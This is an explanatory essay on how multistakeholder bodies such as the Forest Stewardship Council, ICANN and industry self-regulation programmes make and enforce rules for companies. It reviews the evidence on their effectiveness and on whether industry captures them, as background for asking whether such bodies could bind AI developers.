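# What multistakeholder forums have achieved in technology governance and what that implies for AI

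## What is a multistakeholder body, and how can it bind a company?

A multistakeholder body is an organisation or forum in which companies, civil society groups and sometimes governments or technical experts discuss issues or make decisions together. Such bodies certify timber, coordinate the internet's domain names and assess how technology firms treat their users' rights. Most date from the late 1990s or later. Some have written burdensome rules that companies obey, while others have mainly held meetings. The main question for AI is whether such a body could make the developers of the most capable models do something they would rather not do, which depends largely on what a company loses by refusing.

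Scholars have not settled on a definition of a multistakeholder body. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, require at least two of four classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), working together on an issue they regard as public, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. This excludes associations of firms and treaties among states, which involve only one class of actor, and any arrangement in which one party commands and the rest obey. The definition allows 22 forms, because there are eleven possible combinations of actors and each can give its members either equal or different powers. People also apply the label to many arrangements that fit none of these forms. Raymond and DeNardis conclude that even in internet governance, where the term is most popular, practice often falls short of the rhetoric.

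### From Rio to Tunis

Scholte's *Multistakeholderism* (2020) notes that business, charities and governments have worked together on global problems since the nineteenth century. Accounts of the modern practice usually start with the UN Conference on Environment and Development, held in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where governments adopted Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development. Agenda 21 (United Nations, 1992) describes "broad public participation in decision-making" as a fundamental prerequisite and devotes a chapter to each of nine "major groups", among them women, indigenous people, trade unions, farmers, scientists and business. These groups could present their views, but states still ran the processes. Scholte calls this arrangement "ancillary". An "executive" body, by contrast, makes and administers rules itself and answers to no intergovernmental organisation.

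The certification schemes of the 1990s were executive bodies. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, describes how campaign groups bypassed the state and put pressure on companies through supply chains. If a retailer wants labelled wood, its suppliers have a reason to seek the label, and so do forest owners. *The New Regulators* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, reports a two-year search for bodies that set standards for companies or governments in more than one country and that seat more than one kind of stakeholder. The search found 45. Over 80% dated from before 2010, and only three had started in the most recent five years.

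The idea then entered international diplomacy through a dispute over the internet. The US Commerce Department held a contract with ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, and many governments disliked what they saw as American control of domain names. After a first UN summit in Geneva in 2003 left the matter open, Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, set up a working group of 40 people to define internet governance. Raymond and DeNardis point out that most were senior government officials and none came from the leading technical bodies that kept the network running. In Tunis in 2005, the World Summit on the Information Society adopted the group's definition, under which governments, the private sector and civil society develop shared rules "in their respective roles". Those roles are unequal, since the next paragraph of the Tunis text calls authority over public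 policy "the sovereign right of States".

### What the different kinds can do to a company

The same summit created the Internet Governance Forum, the clearest case of a forum that only discusses. Its mandate, which IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF* reproduces, opens with the verbs "discuss" and "facilitate discourse". A company that dislikes what it hears at the annual meeting can ignore it.

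Certifiers can withhold their label from companies that don't meet their standards. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes standards for logging, and forest owners who pass an audit may sell their wood under its label. Levin (2014) stresses that schemes like this have no sovereign power behind them and must build their own authority. In practice, that authority depends mostly on how much the product's buyers and sellers value the label.

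ICANN is different again because it controls a resource by contract. A firm that wants to run a new ending for web addresses has to accept the obligations in an agreement with ICANN, because no rival offers an alternative.

In a fourth kind of scheme, companies pledge to follow a set of principles and outsiders assess whether they do. The Global Network Initiative, which deals with free expression and privacy at technology companies, works this way. A company that falls short risks losing its membership and some damage to its reputation. The model depends heavily on the assessment. Oil and mining companies that join the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights promise, among other things, to record allegations of abuse by their security guards, but MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found no monitoring beyond the members' own voluntary reports.

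All four kinds differ from the self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and at least partly runs for itself. Companies usually set one up when they share a reputation. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examines Responsible Care, a programme that the main trade association of American chemical makers launched in 1989. The industry's favourable rating had fallen from 30% to 14% over the decade, and after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures but did not set pollution levels that firms had to meet.

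Shared reputation also gives each firm a reason to cheat. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the damage from a failure often falls on the whole industry, so a firm can skip the work and still benefit from the reputation that others earn. State supervision is one remedy. American nuclear operators have their own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a federal regulator backs it. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable arrangement for its codes.

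### The chain from rule to conduct

Six conditions must be met before a rule changes what a company does. The body must adopt the rule, and the rule must cover the companies that matter. Someone must detect breaches, someone with authority must decide against the company, and a sanction must follow. Leaving the body must also be worse for the company than complying.

Some bodies lack one or more of these. The Internet Governance Forum adopts no rules. Responsible Care had rules, but they covered only the association's 180 or so members, which made most of the industry's output by volume. Those members assessed themselves once a year, and no outsider had to check the results. A board of chemical executives would have decided any case against a member, and antitrust law limited the penalties they could agree on. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King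 and Lenox wrote, it had expelled no member for failing to meet the codes.

Detection and sanctions are often missing elsewhere too. Of the 45 bodies in the 2017 count, 41 evaluated their members, but only 15 required anyone to publish the evaluations. Ten had no power to sanction a member. Another nine said they could sanction members but did not require an evaluation or did not require a report of one, so it is hard to see how they would know when to act. The researchers took these facts from the bodies' own websites and did not check whether anyone had ever used the powers, so enforcement could well be weaker in practice.

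Founders of such bodies have the least control over the last link, what a company loses by leaving. Kern (2004) credits the FSC's success partly to two sanctions: the scheme can withdraw a certificate, and outside campaigners can organise a boycott. Kern also notes that the FSC competes with other forest labels in many countries. A forest owner who finds one standard too strict can look for another.

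A little arithmetic shows why a single gap is enough. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will comply with a rule if

cost of complying < chance of detection × chance of an adverse decision × the smaller of (cost of the sanction, cost of leaving).

The last term is the smaller of the two costs because a company will leave if the sanction would cost it more than leaving. In an invented example, compliance costs $10 million, the sanction costs $50 million, leaving would cost $80 million, and the chances of detection and of an adverse decision are each one half. The expected penalty is $12.5 million, so the company complies. If a rival scheme opens and cuts the cost of leaving to $5 million, the company leaves, however good the auditors are and however large the fine. If the chance of detection falls to zero instead, the expected penalty is zero, and no increase in the fine can make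 up for that.

Managers also respond to embarrassment and habit, and some scholars think these are enough to make self-regulation work. They argue that an industry can shame its laggards in closed meetings, change what managers consider normal, and spread techniques that pay for themselves. King and Lenox tested this view against the harsher one by comparing firms in Responsible Care with firms outside it. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong social pressure and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. They studied only one programme in one country, but it was a favourable case for the gentler theory, since it held thousands of meetings a year and had chief executives sign the self-assessments. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* concludes more broadly from the research that successful programmes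 rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

### Legitimacy, capture and effectiveness

Whether a multistakeholder body should have the power to bind a company is a question of legitimacy, separate from whether it can. Legitimacy can mean that people in fact accept a body's right to make rules, or that they would be justified in accepting it. *Beyond Black and White* (2024), an article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, discusses the growing confusion between the first, descriptive sense and the second, normative one. A survey can show acceptance if it reaches people outside the membership, but showing that acceptance is justified takes an argument, usually based on who takes part, how the body reaches decisions and what results it gets.

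Multistakeholder bodies have a poor record of including the people their rules are supposed to protect, such as workers or villagers near a mine. Only 6 of the 44 bodies that disclosed the make-up of their boards gave these people a seat. But wider participation can make a body less effective. *The Practice and Craft of Multistakeholder Governance* (Verhulst, 2016) reviewed seven internet bodies and found that seeking legitimacy sometimes conflicts with seeking effectiveness.

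A regulator is captured when the companies it is meant to regulate control its rules or decisions, at the expense of its stated purpose. Verhulst quotes a commission on internet governance that defined "multi-stakeholder" to mean that affected parties can take part but "no single interest can unilaterally capture control". Some existing bodies don't appear to meet this definition. At three of the bodies in the 2017 count, including the Program for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, industry held at least four times as many board seats as any other group, with no voting rule to balance the numbers.

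But industry's share of seats is weak evidence for or against capture. Civil society was the largest group on 18 boards and industry on 16, but a minority that funds the body or holds the technical knowledge may still get its way. Showing capture requires evidence from the body's decisions, such as drafts weakened after companies objected, complaints that were never acted on, or votes that split along industry lines and went against the body's own purpose. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* also warns against assuming that all such processes are captured because some are.

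Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that a body causes, compared with what would have happened without it. Not every benefit that follows a body's creation qualifies. Barnett and King found that after American chemical firms set up their self-regulatory programme, an accident at one firm did less harm to the others. This benefited the industry, but it is not evidence that the plants became safer, because a programme could shield firms from blame, whether or not they were at fault, without preventing any leaks.

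### Why membership is not evidence of effect

Multistakeholder bodies often publish how many members they have, but membership does not show whether a body changes what companies do. The 45 bodies in the 2017 count covered more than 9,000 companies, including 65 of the world's 500 largest, and the researchers said they had not measured effectiveness. A company may join because it already does what the rules require, or it may join and change nothing. A body can also attract more members by asking less of them, so a rising total may even be a sign of weak rules.

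The selection effect distorts comparisons of members with non-members, because the companies that joined already differed from those that did not. Suppose certified forests lose 0.20% of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 0.80%, so that certification seems to save 0.60 percentage points a year. If the certified forests were losing only 0.25% a year before they joined, because their owners were already careful or the land was too remote to be worth clearing, the apparent gain shrinks to 0.05 points.

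Even 0.05 is provisional, because it is correct only if nothing else changed in the meantime. We can check by looking at what happened to uncertified forests over the same years and assuming that certified forests would have followed the same trend without certification. The answer then depends on how fast the uncertified forests were losing trees at the start, which the example has not yet specified.

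| Uncertified forests' earlier annual loss (invented) | Change since then, uncertified | Change since then, certified | Annual loss that certification prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | −0.05 points | −0.05 points | none |
| 0.80% | none | −0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.60% | +0.20 points | −0.05 points | 0.25 points |

In the first row, forest clearing slowed everywhere and certification had no effect. In the third row, pressure on forests rose but certified owners resisted it, so the simple before-and-after figure understates certification's effect by a factor of five.

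Selection can also make a useful programme look harmful. King and Lenox describe how a dirty firm gains from joining a programme that cannot keep it out, because outsiders cannot tell it apart from the cleaner members. If enough such firms join, members will perform worse on average than non-members, even if the programme did some good.

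## Has forest certification protected forests, and who controls its rules?

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was founded in 1993, and researchers have since compared the forests it certifies with similar uncertified ones. Certified forests have lost fewer trees in some places but not in others, and most studies of whole countries find no sign that certification slows forest loss. Companies have only a minority of the votes on FSC's rules, but they can switch to a rival label that the industry founded, which limits how much FSC can require of them.

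### How FSC makes and enforces its rules

Environmental groups founded FSC because governments had not acted together against deforestation, as Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues recount in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (2025). Its members vote in a General Assembly with three chambers, for economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes and splits them equally between members from the global North and the global South. Businesses from the global North therefore share one sixth of the vote, however many of them join.

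The standard has ten principles and 57 criteria. Among other things, a certified company must protect threatened species and must not turn natural forest into farmland or plantations. National groups adapt the criteria to local conditions, but the international text sets a minimum.

FSC leaves inspections to outside auditors, which its accreditation company, Assurance Services International, approves and supervises. The forest company chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing a customer. A certificate lasts five years, with an audit every year. An auditor who finds a breach issues a corrective action request, a written demand to fix the problem, normally within three months if the breach is serious and within a year if it is minor. If the company does not fix a serious breach in time, the auditor suspends the certificate, and the company cannot sell its wood as certified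 until it does.

Wolff and Schweinle's 2022 review, *Effectiveness and Economic Viability of Forest Certification*, excluded studies that assessed certification only by counting these requests, because such studies do not measure what happens in the forest.

FSC also tracks wood from the forest to the shop, a process it calls chain of custody. Every business that owns the wood along the way, such as a sawmill or a printer, needs its own certificate, or the final product can't be sold as FSC-certified. Products with FSC's "Mix" label may also contain wood from uncertified forests if someone has checked it for the worst practices, such as illegal logging. Auditors normally examine one company's books at a time, so they can miss fraud that involves both a buyer and a seller. To catch such fraud, FSC compares buyers' and sellers' records in special investigations of particular supply chains.

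FSC's heaviest sanction is to cut all ties with a company. Its policy for doing so covers everything the company does, including on uncertified land. Without it, a company could have one well-run forest certified while clearing another.

### What happened inside certified forests

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests can get the direction of certification's effect wrong. *Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC Certification Help Avoid Deforestation* (Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues, 2019) used satellite maps to measure forest loss between 2000 and 2010 in logging concessions in Cameroon, Congo, Gabon and the Central African Republic. Losses averaged 593 hectares in the 25 FSC-certified concessions and 454 hectares in the 194 active concessions without an approved management plan, which made certification look harmful.

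The two groups differed in ways that affect deforestation, however. The researchers therefore matched each certified concession with others that resembled it on ten characteristics, including steepness, distance to roads and the density of nearby settlements. They then calculated

effect = average, over all certified concessions, of (its own loss − the average loss of its matches).

The matched concessions lost 1,107 hectares on average. Certified concessions had therefore lost 514 hectares less than expected, a reduction of 46%.

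FSC cannot take credit for all of this. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than the usual 5%, and FSC issued its first certificates in the region in 2005, about halfway through the decade. Every certified concession also had a government-approved management plan, which national law requires, while the matched concessions had none. The 60 concessions whose plans were approved between 2000 and 2005 lost 74% less forest than their own matches, and most of the FSC concessions had plans from those years. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the certificate from that of the plan. Tritsch and colleagues treat the certificate partly as a sign that a company is carrying out its plan, which approval alone does not show. If they are right, FSC's auditors may have helped make the legal requirement for management plans effective.

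Loggers in the Brazilian Amazon usually take only a few trees. The greater danger is that logging makes the forest easier for farmers to reach and clear. In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) examined whether certification prevents such clearing in the states of Pará and Rondônia, using data from 2001 to 2019. They divided the forest into pixels and matched certified ones with pixels in forests that the law also reserves for sustainable logging but that were not certified, or not yet certified. FSC's summary of the work lists distance from roads, sawmills and cities among the matched characteristics.

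Certified forests differed systematically from the others from the start. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that certification lowered the probability of deforestation, although the effect varied between regions and did not hold up in every test. This is better evidence for FSC than the Congo Basin study, because both groups of forests had the same legal status. Matching on roads and distances can't establish whether the owners who sought certification were more vigilant. As a check, the researchers also ran a model that removes any fixed difference between pixels, including an owner's vigilance if it stayed constant.

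An earlier study by the same researchers, *Does certification change the trajectory of tree cover in working forests* (Rana and Sills, 2017), found weaker evidence that certification reduces tree loss. It followed ten certified forests in Brazil, Gabon and Indonesia until 2012, and compared each with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of uncertified forests with similar earlier tree loss. Rana and Sills did the same for forests that had never been certified, to see how large a difference could arise by chance. The certified forests lost less tree cover than their synthetic controls in most years, but the difference was rarely larger than chance could explain. In the three forests with the closest matches, certification reduced loss in the year after it began and again in 2012, and the effects were statistically significant in Brazil and Indonesia.

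FSC has cited the 2024 study to support its claim that responsible forest management is a "proven" solution for the climate and biodiversity. That conclusion is too strong for a study of two Brazilian states, especially when results from elsewhere vary so much. The table shows some of these results, mostly as summarised by Dröge and colleagues. The Indonesian figure comes from *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests* (Doswald, Murat and Prowse, 2025), a review for the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries.

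| Country | What the researchers compared | Estimated effect of FSC certification |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Matched pixels, before and after certification | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | Villages near certified concessions and matched villages near uncertified ones | Deforestation 5 percentage points lower, 2000–2008 |
| Peru | Matched pixels over time | 0.1% less forest loss in one of three regions |
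| Cameroon | Matched pixels over time | 0.03% less forest loss in one of four regions |
| Mexico | Matched forests, before and after certification | No significant effect, 2000–2012 |
| Sweden | Matched certified and uncertified forests | No reduction in forest degradation |

The results from Peru and Cameroon are close to zero and may be due to chance. If certification had no effect anywhere in Cameroon, independent tests in four regions, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would still produce at least one false positive 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

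The large Chilean result concerns whether certified companies replace natural forest with plantations, which they decide themselves. They have less control over farmers and settlers. The 2017 study by Rana and Sills suggests the same. In Brazil, certification consistently reduced the loss of small patches of trees, probably because companies logged more carefully, but it had no consistent effect on large patches, which outsiders had probably cleared for farming.

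Doswald and colleagues reviewed studies from developing countries that could support a causal claim and found only five on certification. Four dealt with FSC and one with shade-grown coffee in Ethiopia. The studies measured outcomes too differently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The coffee study and the Indonesian FSC study found less deforestation, but the other three found no consistent benefit. One of those three was a 2018 version of Rana and Sills's work on ten forests. According to the reviewers, it found that certification reduced tree loss in Indonesia, made no difference in Gabon and increased loss in Brazil.

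Wolff and Schweinle's review admitted a wider range of methods, but only 11 of its 98 studies dealt with deforestation. They classed 54% of the results on deforestation as positive, 46% as neutral and none as negative. This is mildly encouraging, but such a count gives a tiny effect in one region of Cameroon the same weight as a large one in Chile.

### Wildlife in certified forests

Satellite images don't show hunting or other damage beneath the canopy, so some researchers have counted animals and plants instead. Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino (2023), in *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, found 57 relevant studies and combined the results of the 15 that had measured wildlife in both certified and uncertified forests. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.8 large.

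Across all groups, the number of animals and plants barely differed (0.03). Mammals were clearly more abundant in certified forests (0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.97). Certified forests also had more species (0.79), but this figure came from only ten measurements, eight of them of plants. Individual results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular forest.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the raw figures from the Congo Basin, because companies may have certified land that was already richer in wildlife. Certification could plausibly help mammals, though, by reducing hunting. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* explains that logging roads open remote forest to hunters. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give their workers access to other meat and send out rangers. A 2024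 study of Gabon and the Republic of Congo, cited by Dröge and colleagues, found more large mammals in certified forests, including critically endangered forest elephants and western lowland gorillas. Another study in Gabon used sound recordings and found no difference between certified and non-certified forests in the number of kinds of vocal animals.

Matias and colleagues also looked at ten studies that compared certified forest, which companies still log, with protected or untouched forest. Five found no difference, four found that certified forest was worse and one found that it was better. These studies help someone choosing between logging and a nature reserve, but they don't show what certification adds to a forest that companies will log anyway.

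### Why the national figures don't move

Dröge and colleagues found no sign that certification reduced forest loss in 122 countries between 2005 and 2019. They used satellite data and allowed for income, population growth, corruption and other influences on forests. More certification was associated with slightly more loss, with a 10% increase in coverage corresponding to an increase in loss of less than 0.01%. This does not mean that certification harms forests, because satellites record a harvested patch as lost tree cover even if the trees will grow back, and certified forests are managed for harvesting. The researchers found no significant link in either direction between certification and the net change in forest cover over 20 years, which includes regrowth.

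In a newer study, *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (2026), Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer examined 2013 to 2023 using a statistical model that allows for lasting differences between countries. They too found no link between certification and lower forest loss. They caution that certification is not random and that forests might have disappeared faster without it.

By contrast, Boubacar and Sissoko's *Sustainable forest management through certification and wood products trade* (2025) examined 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and concluded that FSC certification increased forest cover, most of all in low- and middle-income countries. Dröge and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Boubacar and Sissoko used figures that governments report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which counts logged land as forest as long as its owners intend it to remain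 in forest use. Satellite data are the better guide to where trees have disappeared because they don't depend on what governments choose to report, although they don't always distinguish a harvest from permanent clearing.

The national results are consistent with the favourable local ones. FSC had certified about 5% of the world's forest by 2019. Without certification, a hypothetical country loses 1% of its trees a year in every forest. If it certifies 5% of its forest and certification cuts the loss there by a fifth, the national rate falls only to 0.99%. A small change in crop prices or the weather could hide an effect of that size.

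In the same study, Taylor and colleagues also found no link between a country's protected area and its forest loss, although they cite earlier research in which protected areas established between 2000 and 2012 lost about 72% less forest than unprotected land. If the national method misses an effect that large, its failure to detect an effect of certification is weak evidence that none exists.

Certification is also scarce where deforestation is worst. FSC began as a response to the destruction of tropical forests, but about 85% of certified forest is in Europe and North America. Dröge and colleagues attribute the low uptake in the tropics to high costs and weak government. Forests may also be easier to certify in countries with good forest laws, in which case those laws would account for some of the protection that certification appears to give.

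Logging may also move elsewhere. According to Taylor and colleagues, an earlier study of the years 2002 to 2011 found evidence that forest loss had shifted to uncertified land. Such shifts can cancel out certification's gains and also lead local studies to overstate them. If certifying a forest saves 100 hectares but 60 hectares of clearing move to the uncertified forest next door, the country has saved 40 hectares. A researcher who compares the two forests will find a difference of 160 hectares, four times the national gain.

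Better maps would settle some of these questions. FSC holds data on the boundaries of certified forests but doesn't publish a complete set, and neither does the largest rival scheme. Without complete boundary data, Taylor and colleagues could not compare certified and uncertified land directly. In *FSC and PEFC Alone Cannot Halt Global Deforestation* (2026), an article on the timber trade website Wood Central, an anonymous forest certification expert objected that their study had not compared losses inside certified forests with losses outside them. The criticism is fair, but the schemes could do more than anyone to make such a comparison possible.

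### Do companies control the rules?

FSC's voting system makes it hard for companies to take over. The economic chamber has a third of the votes, no matter how many companies join it. Even if its members voted as a bloc for a weaker rule, they would need at least another sixth of the total vote from social or environmental members to reach half.

FSC's main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), had no comparable safeguard in the 2017 count. European forestry associations set it up in 1999 as a more flexible alternative to FSC. Dröge and colleagues note that many voting members of PEFC's General Assembly are close to the industry. National bodies write their own standards, and PEFC endorses those that meet its requirements. This suits local conditions, but it can also produce standards that require little more than companies already do. The schemes PEFC endorses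 include the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American forest and paper industry launched in the 1990s. Matias and colleagues describe PEFC and the Initiative as self-regulation and FSC as the only real multistakeholder scheme among the main forest labels.

A rival label reduces what a company loses by leaving FSC. Saving money can matter a good deal, because certification doesn't always pay for itself. Wolff and Schweinle classed half of the findings on its economic effects as positive, a third as negative and the rest as mixed. By 2019 PEFC covered 320 million hectares, against just over 200 million for FSC. By Taylor and colleagues' figures, PEFC's area grew from 262 million hectares in 2013 to 300 million in 2023, while FSC's fell. Both schemes suspended their certificates in Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and FSC's total fell because it lost so much land there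 and in Belarus, not because of leniency.

About 1.8% of the world's forest is certified under both FSC and PEFC, which is more than a third of the area that FSC covers. The owners of this forest have not used PEFC to avoid FSC's rules, presumably because some of their customers insist on FSC.

Competition has changed both sides. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative began as an industry code and later added independent audits and a board with equal economic, social and environmental chambers, much like FSC's. FSC made its label easier for manufacturers to use by allowing products that mix certified and uncertified wood. Dröge and colleagues write of "a degree of convergence" but still judge FSC stricter, for example in its rules on auditors' independence. They expected this strictness to reduce forest loss but found no difference between FSC and PEFC. In the Swedish study, too, neither label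 reduced forest degradation. There are too few studies of PEFC to conclude that the two work equally well, but nobody has yet shown that FSC's fairer distribution of votes leads to healthier forests.

A recent complaint in Britain made PEFC's advertising more accurate but did not require anyone to manage a forest differently. In 2026 Friends of the Earth and RimbaWatch, a Malaysian think tank, reported deforestation and violations of indigenous people's rights in forests certified under Malaysia's PEFC-endorsed scheme. Friends of the Earth then complained to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority. Speare-Cole (2026) reports in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC's British arm removed a claim that certification proves wood comes from sustainably managed forests. Its website now says only that the wood comes from certified forests or from suppliers assessed against PEFC's standards.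 The regulator settled the case informally, without a ruling. PEFC UK said the changes did not mean it accepted the allegations, and the council that runs the Malaysian scheme disputed the report's credibility.

FSC has also relaxed a rule, as some large companies wanted. For years it refused to certify most plantations on land converted from natural forest after 1994. In 2022 its members voted to move the cut-off to the end of 2020, on condition that the companies responsible make up for the damage. Critics said the change rewarded deforestation. FSC argued that a permanent ban gives a company no reason to restore what it destroyed. The economic chamber could not have passed the change alone, so the vote is poor evidence of capture, even if companies gained from it.

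### Cutting ties, and acting late

FSC has used its heaviest sanction against some large companies. In 2007 it cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper, one of the world's biggest paper makers, over the destruction of rainforest in Indonesia. The company could no longer use FSC's name or label, but it went on clearing natural forest for years. In 2013 it promised to stop, after a Greenpeace campaign persuaded major customers, including the toy maker Mattel, to stop buying from it.

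The order of events suggests that losing contracts mattered more to the company than losing the label. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because FSC's decision also gave campaigners a strong argument to put to buyers. FSC did not readmit the company when it made its promise, and ten years later the two sides were still working on the terms for its return, including how it would repair past damage to forests and communities.

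FSC was slower to act against Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian company with large sawmills in Romania. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, accused the company of buying illegally logged wood. The company denied doing so knowingly. WWF Germany, a conservation group, filed a complaint with FSC that autumn. An FSC-appointed panel recommended cutting ties with the company, but in December 2016 FSC's board put it on probation instead. Environmental groups protested, and FSC cut ties in February 2017.

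The board's first decision favoured a large company over the advice of FSC's own investigators, which would support a charge of capture. Its reversal within months counts against that charge, since a captured body would have had little reason to give way. The case also shows how much FSC relies on outsiders, because a campaign group did the first investigation and public pressure helped bring about the final decision. The company later introduced GPS tracking for the trucks that deliver its logs. It also kept its PEFC certificate, so it could still offer customers a sustainability label.

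Some environmental groups have left FSC. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation left in 2010, complaining that certified companies were still logging forests of high conservation value. Greenpeace International, which had helped to found FSC, ended its membership in March 2018. It said that FSC could improve forestry when companies and auditors applied the rules properly, but that it no longer trusted certification alone to protect forests consistently, especially where government is weak. WWF, another early supporter, remained a member.

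Rana and Sills found that certification can be especially useful where government is weak and the pressure to clear forest is high. This seems to contradict Greenpeace's conclusion, but they could both be right. Greenpeace asked whether certified forests reliably meet FSC's standard, while Rana and Sills asked whether they lose fewer trees than they would have lost without a certificate. A badly policed forest can fall short of the standard and still be better protected than it would have been uncertified, if the forests around it are disappearing faster.

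When a campaign group leaves FSC, the environmental chamber keeps its third of the votes and the remaining members share it, so companies gain no votes. But FSC loses some of the people most likely to investigate and complain about a certified company. In the Romanian case, the complaint came from an organisation that had chosen to stay.

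## How does ICANN enforce its rules, and who holds it to account?

A company cannot stay in the business of selling .com or .org addresses without a contract with ICANN, whereas a forest owner can switch to a rival certification label. ICANN can therefore enforce rules that most private regulators could not. But the companies under contract can block new rules if they act together, and outsiders who have proved that ICANN broke its own bylaws have often gained little.

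### The root zone and the contracts

Computers on the internet find each other by number. The domain name system turns a memorable name, such as example.org, into one of these numbers, working through the name from right to left. A computer first contacts a root server to find which machines keep the records for .org. Those machines direct it to the ones that keep the records for example.org, which supply the number. Internet providers store recent answers, so most lookups skip the early steps.

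The root zone is the list that the root servers publish. It has fewer than 1,500 entries, one for each ending, or "top-level domain". Each entry lists the machines responsible for that ending. If an ending is missing from the list, almost nobody can reach the addresses that use it.

ICANN decides which generic endings go on the list and who runs them. The company that runs an ending, such as Verisign for .com, is called its registry and needs an agreement with ICANN. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell names to the public and need ICANN's accreditation. *Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026) counts 3,022 accredited registrars and just under 252 million generic domains, which make up 63% of all domains.

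This leverage depends on habit as well as law. Twelve organisations, including universities and US government agencies, run the root servers, and in theory they could publish a different list. Alternative roots with extra endings exist, but they have stayed small because an address that works for only some users is of little use.

ICANN has much less power over country endings such as .uk and .cn. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains, notes that the operators of these endings have no contract with ICANN on how to handle abuse. ICANN has also been careful not to use the root zone to punish countries. In 2022, after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove .ru, and ICANN refused.

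### From working group to breach notice

The emails that warn people their domain is about to expire are a result of ICANN's policy process. In 2008 the committee that represents individual internet users asked ICANN's staff to look into cases where owners had lost their names by missing a renewal. The Council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes policy for generic endings, set up a working group in 2009. The group reported in 2011, and the Council and ICANN's Board approved its proposals that year. Since August 2013, registrars have had to send at least two reminders before a name expires and another soon afterwards.

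Registries and registrars agree in their contracts with ICANN to obey future "consensus policies" on a fixed list of subjects. Once the Board adopts a policy, it binds all of them without a new contract, including those that opposed it.

ICANN's compliance staff then enforce the rule. They ask a registrar for evidence that it has complied, either after a complaint or as part of an audit. If a serious problem continues, they send an escalated notice and then a formal notice of breach, as ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025) explains. Breach notices are public, and a registrar normally has 21 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, ICANN can suspend its right to sell new names, or end its accreditation and move its customers to another registrar.

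The Council decides by vote which rules get this far. Its members sit in two houses, one for companies with ICANN contracts and one for everyone else.

| House | Members | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 |
| | Registrars | 3 |
| | Independent appointee | 1 |
| Non-contracted parties | Businesses, trademark owners and internet providers | 6 |
| | Non-commercial users, including civil society | 6 |
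| | Independent appointee | 1 |

To bind companies, a policy needs two thirds of the votes in each house, or three quarters in one house and a simple majority in the other. If all six registry and registrar members vote against a rule, it fails, even if the other fourteen members support it. The three registry members can't block a rule alone, because the registrars and the appointee would still be a majority of their house. Registries and registrars can't pass a rule alone either, since they would need at least seven votes from the other house.

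The GNSO chooses only two of the Board's 16 voting directors. When the Council has passed a policy by the required margin, the Board can reject it only if more than two thirds of the directors think it would be against the interests of ICANN or its community.

Governments have no vote on the Council. They sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which sends advice to the Board. If no government formally objects to a piece of advice, the Board needs a 60% vote to reject it and must first look for a compromise.

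The June 2026 briefing *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), shows how slowly such advice can work. In June 2025 governments advised the Board to urge the Council to start work on criminals' bulk purchases of domains and on whether a registrar that finds one malicious domain should have to check the customer's other domains. The Council launched work on the second problem that December and postponed the first. The working group aims to publish an initial report by February 2027, and the proposal will then still need approval from the Council and the Board. ICANN's Business Constituency (BC) complained in its *Comment on The Preliminary Issue Report on a Policy Development Process* (2025) that the policy process was no longer nimble enough to deal with abuse.

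### Keeping the system running and settling trademark disputes

ICANN's most basic task is to keep domain names working everywhere, and they have worked with few serious interruptions since it was founded in 1998. ICANN's *The Multistakeholder Model* (2024) credits this stability, including the network's performance during the Covid-19 pandemic, to multistakeholder governance. But registries, internet providers and the root server operators all had strong reasons of their own to keep the system running, and there is no second internet run differently to compare it with.

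The case for ICANN is stronger where its contracts make companies prepare for failure. Registries must deposit copies of their data with an outside firm and accept that an emergency operator may take over if their systems fail. In December 2017 the systems behind .wed, a small domain ending for weddings, failed, and Nominet, the British registry, took over under this scheme. A failing company has little incentive to pay for its own replacement, so the takeover probably wouldn't have happened without the contract.

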